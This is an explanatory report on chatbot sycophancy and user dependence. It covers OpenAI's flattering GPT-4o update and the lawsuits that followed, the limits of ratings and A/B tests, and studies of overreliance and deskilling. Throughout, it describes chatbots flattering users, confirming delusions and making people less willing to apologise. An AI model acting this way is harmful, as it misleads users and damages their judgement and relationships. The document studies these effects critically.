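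Still, even a vague warning can deserve a good deal of weight, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose 5% of candidate updates are seriously sycophantic, and testers say a model feels off for 80% of those and 20% of the others. After a warning, the chance that the candidate is sycophantic rises from 5% to about 17% (0.04 ÷ 0.23). If users like flattery, sycophantic candidates might win their A/B tests 90% of the time and others 50%, so a win would raise the chance further, to about 27%.

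This assumes that testers and users react independently, and nobody has published the real rates. But it shows why the A/B result should not have counted against the testers' doubts. When the concern is that a model is too agreeable, users' approval is no reason to dismiss it. Whether a 27% risk justifies a delay is a value judgement, but OpenAI could have spent a few more days reading conversations before making it.

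OpenAI's next decision also suggests that a missing test was not the whole problem. It restored a version from late March, known internally as GG. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than the version before. This time the company knew about the flaw and accepted it for measurable gains. This was defensible, because going further back would have taken real improvements away from a very large number of users. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI's first public explanation, described the restored version as having "more balanced behavior", which was true compared with HH.

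OpenAI also had limited ability to see how GG was affecting people. Its investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

On balance, the overruled warning explains more of the episode than the missing test does, because OpenAI could have acted on the warning without any new test. But the warning was easy to overrule without a test for sycophancy, because testers who say that a model feels wrong are in a weak position against good test results. A sycophancy score would have given them a number to cite.

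Neither explanation requires that anyone meant to hook users. Lambert considers the update a training and evaluation error, and reports that people who train models' behaviour at the leading companies aren't thinking about user retention. This is harder to accept for the company as a whole, given the evidence that HH won partly because users came back daily, but both can be true. The people who trained the model may have been trying to make it pleasant and useful, while the people who chose between versions looked at whether users came back.

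### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, having focused too much on short-term feedback. In its 2 May post, it said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process and treat problems with personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on proxy measurements or testers' judgements, even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to announce even small changes to the model. OpenAI later added release tests for emotional reliance.

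OpenAI's commitment to act on testers' judgements directly addresses the overruled warning. But outsiders can't easily check whether the company keeps this commitment, since they seldom hear about a model it held back because a tester disliked it.

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) states that the company judges ChatGPT's success less by time spent or clicks than by whether users leave having done what they came for, and that "less time in the product is a sign it worked". The company also announced reminders to take a break during long sessions. But it still tracked whether people came back each day, week or month, and treated their return as a sign that they found ChatGPT useful.

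HH had done well on daily returns, so OpenAI had recent evidence that a flattering model could score highly on this measure. The other standard, whether users got what they came for, would be better if OpenAI could measure it, but the statement doesn't explain how. A follow-up survey might be enough for someone who asked about lab results. But someone who came for company could report getting it every evening while their other relationships fell apart.

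GPT-5, which OpenAI released the same month, validated users less and pushed back more against delusional thinking. But users' preferences still influenced which model answered a question. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5*, the company continuously trains the router that makes this choice on signals that include users' preferences between responses and measured correctness.

Some users found GPT-5 cold. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told all employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. In December, Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google and made improving ChatGPT a priority. In his memo, he asked for "better use of user signals", according to Futurism's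 *Sweating AI Bullets*.

A target for daily users gives OpenAI a reason to prefer versions of the chatbot that people return to. The company could reach the target without making the chatbot more flattering, by attracting new people or making the product faster, and by then it had committed to testing for sycophancy. But such a test will protect users only if a poor result can outweigh a gain in usage.

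Users' loyalty to GPT-4o also made it hard to retire. OpenAI tried to remove it when it launched GPT-5, but after protests it reversed the decision for paying customers within days. In January 2026 it announced that it would retire the model on 13 February. By then 0.1% of ChatGPT users chose it every day. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts this at about 100,000 people, based on an estimate of 100 million daily users. Users posted thousands of messages about GPT-4o in the chat during a live interview with Altman, and some tried to build their own copies of the model.

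These protests are hard to interpret. People also complain when a company discontinues an ordinary product they like. A psychologist told Quiroz-Gutierrez that some isolated users might benefit from practising social skills with a friendly chatbot, but that others could grieve its loss as they would a friend's. In a satisfaction survey taken before they lost GPT-4o, both groups would have said they were very happy with it.

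### What the lawsuits allege and what courts have decided

HH was available to all users for only a few days, but the lawsuits over ChatGPT cover a much longer period. Adam Raine, a teenager in California, began talking to the chatbot about suicide in March 2025, before HH's release, and took his own life in April. His parents sued OpenAI in August. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. This count can show that such cases exist, but not how common they are or whether the chatbot caused them.

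OpenAI admits that it released a sycophantic model after its testers had expressed doubts. After the Raine lawsuit, it also acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, but it denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. In its court filing, reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had suicidal thoughts for years before using it.

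The plaintiffs' claims go well beyond what OpenAI admits. In one case, Tech Justice Law Project, an organisation that represents plaintiffs, alleges that the company rushed GPT-4o to market without meaningful safety testing. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits, four months after Florida brought a similar one. The states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). They also cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency. OpenAI's account of the April update supports the claim that the model was sycophantic, but not the claim about intent, which the states would have to prove with other evidence.

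The main rulings so far concern procedure. In February 2026, a California court brought a group of the cases together in San Francisco because they raise common questions of law and fact, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update*. In April, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). OpenAI had argued that the suit duplicated one in state court. Seeborg found the two suits different enough for both to continue, but did not decide whether the model had encouraged the man's delusions.

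*Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (The San Francisco Focal, 2026) reports that the San Francisco group had grown to 33 lawsuits by 1 December 2026. Not all of them are about GPT-4o. In the Lebanese case, a 15-year-old boy began expressing suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT in late March 2026, more than a month after the date OpenAI had set for retiring that model.

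A central dispute in these cases is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would protect the company from the stricter standards of product liability law. The families argue that it is a product, and that choices such as putting emotional intimacy before safety are defects. If the court agrees that ChatGPT is a product, the families could try to show that its design was defective and caused harm, without having to prove that OpenAI was careless.

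## Do high user ratings show that users are not being harmed?

A rating records only whether someone was pleased at that moment, but developers often treat it as evidence that the product is good for people. Users tend to know whether a product works, so their approval is usually a good reason to release it. OpenAI released its flattering update to GPT-4o partly because the people who tried it liked it.

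### What ratings and return visits leave out

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot late at night to write a message to her ex-boyfriend. She likes the result, gives it a thumbs-up and sends it. If she regrets it the next morning, she is unlikely to go back and change her rating, and her ex-boyfriend, who had to read the message, had no way to rate it.

Votes also come only from users who choose to vote. Anthropic warns that these users may not be typical and are more likely to flag conversations that went notably well or badly.

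Return visits cover more people than ratings do, because nobody has to press a button, but they leave out the experience of everyone who stopped using the product. Suppose 1,000 people try a chatbot and 700 like it. By the next month, a tenth of those who liked it and half of the others have stopped using it. Of the 780 who remain, 630 like it. Satisfaction among users has risen from 70% to 81%, although nobody likes the chatbot more than before.

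People who keep using a product may not be doing well either. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which surveyed users of the companion service Character.AI twice, linked sustained companionship with lower well-being, partly through less contact with other people. Perhaps some users kept coming back because their lives were already getting worse. In either case, a developer who measured satisfaction by return visits would have counted them as satisfied.

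### What Anthropic's researchers found in 1.5 million conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, compared users' ratings with signs of harm. They first searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, all from one week in December 2025, for disempowerment. They define this as having inaccurate beliefs about reality, making value judgements that aren't authentically one's own, or acting against one's own values.

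A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are or what they did next. The researchers therefore rated each conversation's potential to disempower the user, from none to severe:

| What the conversation could distort | A severe case | Rate of severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion, such as a government plot against the user | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The user relies on Claude to decide what is right and wrong | 1 in 2,100 |
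| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases of each kind were much more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software. Although severe cases were rare, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

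Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as coding help, leaving about 110,000. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated those. To check its ratings, a person rated 50 conversations on seven scales, covering the three kinds of potential and four risk factors such as attachment to Claude. Opus gave the same rating as the person 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time.

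The 96% is less impressive than it sounds. On a four-level scale, a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level for everything except the severe cases. The researchers also chose the 50 conversations to include many severe ones, so the check doesn't show how often Opus raises a false alarm in ordinary use. If it wrongly rated one in 200 of the 110,000 conversations severe for distorted beliefs, those 550 errors would make up about half of the severe cases. The process probably missed some cases too, since the screening model discarded about 12% of the relevant conversations in a separate test. Sharma and colleagues don't present the rates as precise, and the difference between 1 in 1,300 and 1 in 2,100 shouldn't be given much weight.

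### Did users like these conversations?

The researchers then ran the same classifiers on 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were thumbs-up. The share was higher in conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, for each of the three kinds. The pattern held across subjects, so it doesn't seem to arise just because people who ask about relationships rate more generously than programmers. But nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

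Approval also rose, from 76% in October 2024 to 84% a year later, while moderate and severe potential became more common. The researchers can't say why. Better models may have left users with fewer ordinary failures to complain about, or different people may have started voting. A developer who followed only the votes would have concluded that the year had gone very well.

The pattern partly reversed when a conversation showed signs that the user had been affected. Approval fell below average when users appeared to have adopted Claude's value judgements or acted on its advice against their own values. Some had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted, and later wrote that "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition.

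The classifier identified many of these cases by looking for expressions of regret, and people who say they regret something are unlikely to give it a thumbs-up, so these results don't show that ratings eventually catch the harm. The figures also leave out people who regretted a message but never told Claude. The result for value judgements is especially weak, because the researchers couldn't find any genuine cases to check that classifier against.

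Users who had come to believe something false, and seemed to have acted on it, still gave positive ratings more often than average. Some had ended relationships or confronted people they thought were conspiring against them. Most of these users still held the false belief. Ratings can't reveal this kind of harm because the person affected doesn't know anything is wrong.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether training would encourage such conversations. Developers often train a preference model to predict which replies people would prefer, and use its scores as a reward signal. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations that might lead a model to give disempowering replies, and kept the 360 most likely to do so. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used a preference model to pick the best answer from larger and larger samples. This preference model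 had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies.

Picking replies by its scores barely changed the share that were disempowering. In the earlier calculation about choosing between versions of a chatbot, this would be a correlation of about zero between score and harm. That is better than the users' votes would suggest, but it also means training on these scores wouldn't remove the problem. The LLM judge that labelled the replies was inconsistent, which could have hidden a small effect in either direction.

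### Advice that makes people less willing to apologise

The Claude data can't show that agreeable replies caused anything, because users were not randomly assigned to receive them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) reports three experiments that did use random assignment, with 2,405 participants in the United States.

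In two of the experiments, about 1,600 people imagined themselves in a dispute adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Forum members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. Participants read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, 800 people described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or critical.

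Afterwards, participants rated on seven-point scales how right they thought they were and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising. In the live conversations, those with the sycophantic chatbot felt about one point (25%) more in the right and were about half a point (10%) less willing to repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, where willingness fell by 21% and 28%. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic ones.

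Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher for quality, trusted the chatbot 6% to 9% more, and were 13% more inclined to come back with similar questions. Telling people that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less but didn't reduce its effect on their judgement.

One reason may be that participants didn't recognise the flattery. Stanford University (2026) gives the example of a user who asked whether he was wrong to pretend to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. The model replied that his actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship. This sounds measured and never says he was right. A user who took it for a neutral opinion might well rate it highly.

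Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments compared agreement with disapproval and had no neutral chatbot, because participants tended to read neutral replies as agreement. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more apologetic. In the live conversations, nobody established who had been at fault, and someone who was in the right may have had nothing to apologise for. The experiments also mainly measured what participants intended to do, and nobody followed up with the friends and partners involved.

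But developers often have to choose between these kinds of reply. A developer who chose by quality ratings or by users' intention to return would pick the chatbot that left people less willing to apologise, including in disputes where outsiders had judged them to be wrong.

There is more dispute about how far ordinary chatbots behave this way. Cheng and colleagues also tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, their response to a letter in Science, they accept that any single human comparison is imperfect because people expect a chatbot to be an adviser, an editor and an assistant, sometimes all at once. This makes the 49% figure hard to interpret but doesn't affect the experiments.

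In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it 12 times over three weeks. People with the sycophantic chatbot found their conversations more helpful, but they were slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people than the neutral group was (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They did not spend less time with others. A developer who had only the ratings from each session would have had no reason to look for the difference in satisfaction.

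### How A/B tests select for return visits

If a developer uses the number of returning users to judge A/B tests, repeated testing will push its chatbot towards whatever brings people back, even if nobody at the company intends it.

Suppose a company tests 100 updates over a year, each meant to improve something such as speed or coding. Twenty happen to make the chatbot slightly more flattering, 20 make it slightly less so, and 60 have no effect on flattery. Flattery slightly increases return visits, so the more flattering updates win 60% of their tests, the less flattering ones 40%, and the rest 50%. The company releases the winners, including 12 updates that increase flattery and eight that reduce it. These leave the chatbot four steps more flattering, although nobody proposed this and no single test looked suspicious.

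Other habits could spread the same way. A chatbot might end every answer with a question, or avoid saying "I don't know" because the user might then try a competitor. It might recommend a paid upgrade when a rival offers the same feature for free.

This pressure is much weaker than training on thousands of scored replies, because the company uses each test only to decide whether to keep an update. Updates that make a chatbot more useful also bring people back, and they may pass these tests far more often than flattering updates do. If flattery drove users away, the same process would remove it, but the evidence so far suggests that flattery brings them back. The GPT-4o update did well on daily returns, and Cheng's participants said they were more likely to return to the chatbot that flattered them.

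Short tests may exaggerate the appeal of some features. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. Some used versions designed to build a relationship with them, for example by joking and claiming to have feelings, while others used more formal ones. After the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to four points. They never rated these versions clearly more helpful.

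A company that tested for a few days would mostly have measured the 11 points. A longer test would have better measured how much people liked the chatbot, but not necessarily whether it was good for them. Kirk and colleagues found that people's intentions to seek AI companionship grew even as they found the relationship-seeking versions less appealing, and that the month of use did not detectably improve their psychological or social health.

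### The case for trusting users

Developers should keep collecting ratings, because users report code that doesn't run, invented facts and needless refusals across far more situations than any team of testers could think of. Users also notice some excesses. Kirk's participants preferred a moderately friendly chatbot to the most intense version, and ordinary users complained about GPT-4o's flattery almost as soon as OpenAI released the update.

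Ignoring ratings can also be paternalistic, because someone else then has to decide what is good for the user, and that person may know very little about the user's life. Sharma and colleagues point out that deferring to others isn't harmful in itself, and that a chatbot would also disempower users if it replaced their values with its own, even if the aim was to help them.

Feeling understood has value to users. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three chatbots, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. These people tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. They seem to have known, at least in part, what they were choosing. A company would need a better reason to take that choice away than disliking how the chatbot talks.

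This defence is strongest when people know what they are getting and bear the consequences themselves. Someone who mistakes flattery for an impartial opinion hasn't chosen to be flattered. Even if a man freely chooses a chatbot that always takes his side, his choice doesn't show whether this is good for the friend he never apologises to.

### Telling valued use from harmful use

Ratings record momentary preferences, or what someone wants or likes right now. A considered preference is what they would want after time to think and with the relevant facts. The two often agree. When they differ, most people would want a company to follow their considered preference, just as someone who quit smoking yesterday would rather a friend didn't hand back their cigarettes.

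The simplest way to learn about considered preferences is to ask again later. A month after a conversation about a quarrel, a developer could ask volunteers whether they acted on the advice and would do the same again. The developer would also need to ask people who had stopped using the chatbot.

Users' later answers can mislead too. Someone who leaves a violent partner may regret it the next day even though leaving was right, while someone a chatbot has convinced of a conspiracy theory will probably still approve of the conversation a month later. Evaluators therefore also need evidence from outside the conversation, such as whether the belief was true, what the user gave up, and how other people fared.

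Jonas, the invented student, and Marta, an invented nurse who works nights, both talk to a chatbot for an hour a day and rate it highly. Marta does it when she gets home and her friends are at work. She still sees them at weekends, and in spring she says she would do it again. Jonas has lost touch with his flatmates and his sister. If he says in spring that he wishes someone had pointed this out in October, his use looks harmful despite his high ratings. If he instead says it was the best term of his life, the evidence conflicts, and the company should not decide for him that he is wrong. It could still tell new students what tends to happen to people who use the chatbot as he did.

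To find out what tends to happen to users, a company would need a comparison group, and A/B tests already provide one. They assign versions at random, so a later difference between the groups is probably due to the chatbot. A company could release an update as usual but keep 5,000 volunteers on the old version for three months, then ask them and 5,000 volunteers on the new version about their friendships, their sleep and any advice they regretted taking. This wouldn't delay the release, and the company could still withdraw the update if the answers were bad.

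## How does dependence on an AI system form, and why do tests of single answers miss it?

People use "dependence" for several different problems, so a company that followed volunteers for three months would have to decide which ones to ask about. Jonas, the invented student, may have more than one. He could not concentrate the evening the chatbot was down, which suggests that he needs its companionship. He also has it draft every message to his tutor, and after a year of this he might struggle to write one himself.

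### Three problems that share a name

People are emotionally dependent on an AI system when they need it for comfort or company and this need harms their other relationships or their ability to function. Heavy use alone doesn't meet this definition. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, a review of research on conversational AI, uses "dependence" only where people have lost some control over their use or where that use harms their daily lives. Marta, the invented nurse who talks to a chatbot after night shifts and still sees her friends, would not count as dependent.

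Dependence may form through a loop. A lonely person feels better after talking to a chatbot and turns to it again the next time they feel lonely. The chatbot is always available and rarely disagrees, so friends may start to seem like hard work. The person then sees less of them and becomes lonelier. *Human 2.0?*, a review of AI's effects on well-being, describes the middle step, in which users may come to see AI companions as more attentive than real people and lose some of their motivation to seek human contact.

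Psychologists also distinguish liking something from wanting it. The two usually go together, but people sometimes keep wanting something they enjoy less and less, as happens in some addictions. Kirk and colleagues treat a growing gap between wanting and liking as a sign that dependence may be forming.

Overreliance is accepting more from an AI system, or delegating more to it, than its reliability or the user's own interests warrant. It can start with a sensible decision. Suppose it takes five minutes to check an answer, and the chatbot is wrong once in 50 answers. A user who checks everything spends more than four hours to find each error, so most people would reasonably stop checking. They become overreliant if they still don't check when they ask about a subject on which the chatbot is wrong once in five answers.

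Deskilling is losing an ability, or failing to acquire it, because an AI system does the work instead. People learn by trying things, getting stuck and correcting their mistakes, and a chatbot that answers at once removes most of that practice. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) proposes a second mechanism, in which people who get instant answers come to expect them and so give up sooner when they have to work alone.

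A person can have one of these problems without the others. An accountant whose software never makes a mistake isn't overrelying on it, but she may forget how to do the calculations by hand. Losing that skill may not matter, but it matters more if part of her job is to notice when the software goes wrong. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) raises this concern about programmers, who can check AI-written code only if they can understand code themselves.

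### What a single answer leaves out

Suppose Jonas asks the chatbot for an email requesting a week's extension, and it writes a polite, accurate one. A student with a broken wrist might receive the same email, and so might one who writes well but is in a hurry. Of the three, only Jonas has stopped writing his own emails. An evaluator cannot tell from the email which student received it, even with a stricter scoring rule.

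The effect of each exchange may also be too small to detect. Suppose Jonas has a 20% chance of ringing a friend on any evening, and each evening with the chatbot reduces that chance by 1% of its current value. After the first evening it is 19.8%, and after ninety evenings it is about 8% (0.2 × 0.99^90). A researcher would need more than 600,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the first evening's effect, but only about 130 in each to have the same chance of detecting the effect after ninety evenings. This assumes that the effect compounds steadily, which nobody has shown, but it illustrates how a short test can miss an effect that a longer one would detect.

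Dependence is also a comparison with what would otherwise have happened:

effect on a person = outcome with the AI − outcome without it

Nobody can observe both outcomes for Jonas, so researchers assign many people at random to different conditions and compare the averages. An average may still hide a large harm to a few people and a small benefit to everyone else.

The outline of Jonas's case comes from a paper by Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues. They conclude that evaluators need interactive evaluations, which follow how a model and a person affect each other over many exchanges. They object to testing single replies and to treating all users as alike. They recommend starting from what users want and how they use the system, since someone who delegates a whole report runs different risks from someone who asks for comments on a draft.

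The evaluator then traces a path from the model's behaviour to its effect on people. For example, a chatbot that ends every reply with a question might keep Jonas talking until two in the morning. To test this, a researcher could remove the closing questions for a random half of volunteers and compare the two groups' bedtimes. If the questions delayed sleep, developers could count them automatically in every new model's replies. The expensive study would justify this cheap test of single replies, at least until users or models changed.

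Psychiatrists have reached a similar view from cases in which users developed delusions or became suicidal during long use of a chatbot. In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a viewpoint article in JMIR Mental Health, Morrin (2026) argues that risk often builds over a conversation with no single tipping point. A user may become a little more certain of a mistaken belief with each reply that confirms it. A test that scores only the last message would miss where this began and whether the chatbot ever tried to correct the belief. Morrin compares such tests to an alcohol programme that helps only people who already have jaundice.

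The article recommends scoring every turn and reporting when the first warning sign appears, how the chatbot responds, and whether it keeps trying to help. Medical schools already do something similar when they judge trainee doctors on a whole interview with an actor rather than one scripted line.

Even a complete transcript has limits. Morrin points out that two people can write much the same words in very different states of mind, and that some of the patients at highest risk say the least. The article therefore recommends asking people after a conversation how certain they feel, whether they would consider evidence against their view and how strongly they want to continue, and then finding out how they slept.

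Morrin's proposals mostly concern crises, and the evidence that chatbots cause these crises still consists largely of individual cases. Dependence also takes longer to form than most conversations last. A 40-message test might cover only one of Jonas's ninety evenings.

### Do heavy users fare worse because of the chatbot?

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied users over a longer period, focusing on heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) collected 4,076 survey responses and used automated classifiers to look for emotional signs, such as affection or requests for support, in more than 3 million conversations.

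The researchers then followed about 6,000 of these heavy users over three months. Most of them rarely or never showed any given sign. The signs appeared regularly in the top tenth, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. Most users changed little during the study or showed fewer signs, while a small group showed more, so an average across all users would have looked reassuring. The researchers could not say whether the chatbot or something else in those people's lives caused the increase in the small group.

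The researchers recruited 2,539 people for a four-week experiment, and 981 completed it. Participants had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and could use it for longer. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal topics, practical topics or no set topic. This made nine groups of about 109 people each. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use, which roughly means use that a person can't control.

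Participants in the top tenths by time spent with the chatbot reported significantly less contact with others, more emotional dependence and more problematic use. However, the researchers had not assigned anyone to use it heavily. In the revised version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report no significant effects of the conditions they did assign.

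An invented example shows how heavy users can be worse off than other people even if a chatbot affects nobody. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 people are lonely before they use a chatbot. Half of the lonely people become heavy users, as do 50 of the other 800. Two-thirds of the heavy users are lonely (100 of 150), compared with about 12% of everyone else (100 of 850).

The trial improved on this by measuring loneliness and social contact at the start and looking at how they changed. This accounts for people who were already lonely, but not for events during the month. Someone whose partner leaves in the second week may talk to the chatbot more and feel worse. The trial first measured emotional dependence and problematic use at the end of the first week, so it missed any earlier changes in them.

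An earlier analysis of the trial linked the voice modes to less loneliness and less emotional dependence than text. But it adjusted for how long people used the chatbot, which they chose after the researchers had assigned them a voice. The engaging voice with no set topic was the most common combination among the heaviest users. If the voice encouraged people to talk for longer, this adjustment would hide part of its effect. The finding of no significant effects is more reliable, but so many people dropped out that it can't rule out harm to those who left.

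Participants were on average less lonely at the end of the month, but they also saw less of other people. Because every group used ChatGPT, the study can't show whether it caused either change. A smaller trial did include people without a chatbot. Its 183 participants either talked to a companion chatbot or played word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks, and there was no significant overall difference in social health between the two groups. But ten minutes a day is little compared with Jonas's evenings.

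A trial could test the effects of heavy use directly by randomly assigning limits on it. Researchers could recruit volunteers who already talk to a chatbot for two hours a day and randomly choose half of them to cut down to 30 minutes. If that half began to see more of their friends than the other half did, heavy use had probably been one reason they saw less of them before. This design also avoids asking anyone to increase a habit that might harm them.

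### Wanting a chatbot more while liking it less

In their month-long experiment, Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned people to relationship-seeking or more formal versions of a chatbot and asked them each week how sad they felt when conversations ended. The relationship-seeking versions gradually lost their appeal, but they raised this sadness by about six points out of 100 compared with the more formal ones. Because assignment was random, the difference can't be due to lonely people picking the friendlier chatbot.

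The sadness grew over the month in every group, and slightly faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Most of the growth came in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access. People also felt less understood by the chatbot as time went on. In a human friendship, one would hope for understanding to grow as excitement fades.

At the end, participants could spend a little extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. The odds of saying goodbye were half as high in a separate group who had talked to it only once. This comparison is weaker than the one between versions because Kirk and colleagues did not assign people to the two studies at random. Saying goodbye may also be ordinary politeness, although those who did it reported much more sadness than those who didn't.

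The averages combine four different patterns. Liking and wanting rose together for 45% of participants and fell together for 18%. Another 14% came to like the chatbot more without wanting it more. The remaining 23% wanted it more while liking it less, which might indicate dependence. About one additional person fell into this last group for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a formal one. When people also discussed emotional topics, it was one additional person for every 11.

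If the first figure held for a million users, about 43,000 more of them would show the pattern. The pattern isn't a diagnosis, however, because it depends on the direction of two trends over four weeks, and the approaching end of the experiment probably affected one of them.

The experiment supports part of the proposed loop. Relationship-seeking design can increase attachment, and the increase was largest at a moderate setting, not far above that of the typical model released in 2025. But after a month, this design had not made people lonelier or less connected. People who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. A comparison with people who had talked only once suggests that the political conversations helped and the emotional ones made no difference, but this comparison was not randomised either.

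Trials also have not shown that attachment to a chatbot leads people to lose touch with others. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, even the sycophantic chatbot did not reduce the time people spent with others. Trials of three or four weeks may be too short to show friendships fading.

### Comfort, attachment or addiction?

Some lonely people say that chatbots help them. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached*, describes a survey of students who used the companion app Replika, in which 90% reported loneliness and 90% felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot. *Human 2.0?* summarises interviews with 21 Replika users, who said that their AI friends eased loneliness and that such companions could become addictive.

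Neither study had a comparison group, so they can't show that Replika reduced anyone's loneliness. The survey also missed anyone who had stopped using the app. But the same objections apply to surveys that find that heavy users are lonelier. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a meta-analysis of 21 papers that found links between chatbot use and loneliness in both directions. Lonely people may turn to chatbots, chatbots may make people lonelier, and both could happen to the same person at different times.

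Researchers also disagree about what to call these bonds. Impram, Szabo and their co-authors reviewed 12 studies of robots and chatbots for the journal *Addictive Behaviors Reports* and concluded that none of the evidence amounted to true attachment or a distinct addiction. Dolan explains that in classic psychological theory, a person who is attached to someone wants to stay close to them, turns to them in distress, draws on them for the confidence to explore the world, and suffers when separated from them. The sadness that Kirk's participants felt at the end of a conversation matches only the last of these.

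The criteria for problematic use include losing control over a habit, letting it crowd out other parts of life, and continuing despite real harm. Someone who asks a chatbot for reassurance every night doesn't necessarily meet them.

The review is a good reason to be careful with the word "addiction", but it isn't evidence that chatbots are harmless. It covered a small and incomplete set of studies, some of them about robots, and the records of its original search had been lost. A study that didn't measure whether people had lost control of their use could not have shown addiction, even if some of them had it. Jonas could also lose touch with his sister without meeting the criteria for any diagnosis.

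Researchers often adapt questionnaires on chatbot dependence from scales for social media or smartphone addiction. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that some of the newer ones may mix emotional with practical dependence. A lonely student and a programmer with a deadline in an hour might both agree with the statement "I feel anxious when I can't use the chatbot," so a high score wouldn't show which of them needed company.

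A more specific scale could separate the two. The AI Attachment Scale, developed from studies of 1,259 people, has 15 questions in three groups, which *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* describes as emotional closeness, use of AI in place of human contact, and moral regard for the AI. The second group would be the most informative for Jonas, since a person can feel close to a chatbot and still see their friends as often as before.

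### Taking the AI away

Effects on skills are easier to study. Researchers can let people use an AI system, take it away, then test them and compare their scores with those of people who never had it.

Bastani and colleagues studied nearly 1,000 high school mathematics students in Turkey. According to Knowledge at Wharton, one group practised with GPT Base, which resembled ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which included teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers, and a third had no AI. The GPT Base group solved 48% more practice problems correctly than the group without AI, but scored 17% lower on a later exam that students took without AI. A developer who measured only practice results would have concluded that the product was helping students learn.

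*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) explains that students used GPT Base as a "crutch". Most just asked for the answer. GPT Base was right only 51% of the time, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, and students copied its mistakes without understanding the material. They were therefore over-relying on it as well as learning too little.

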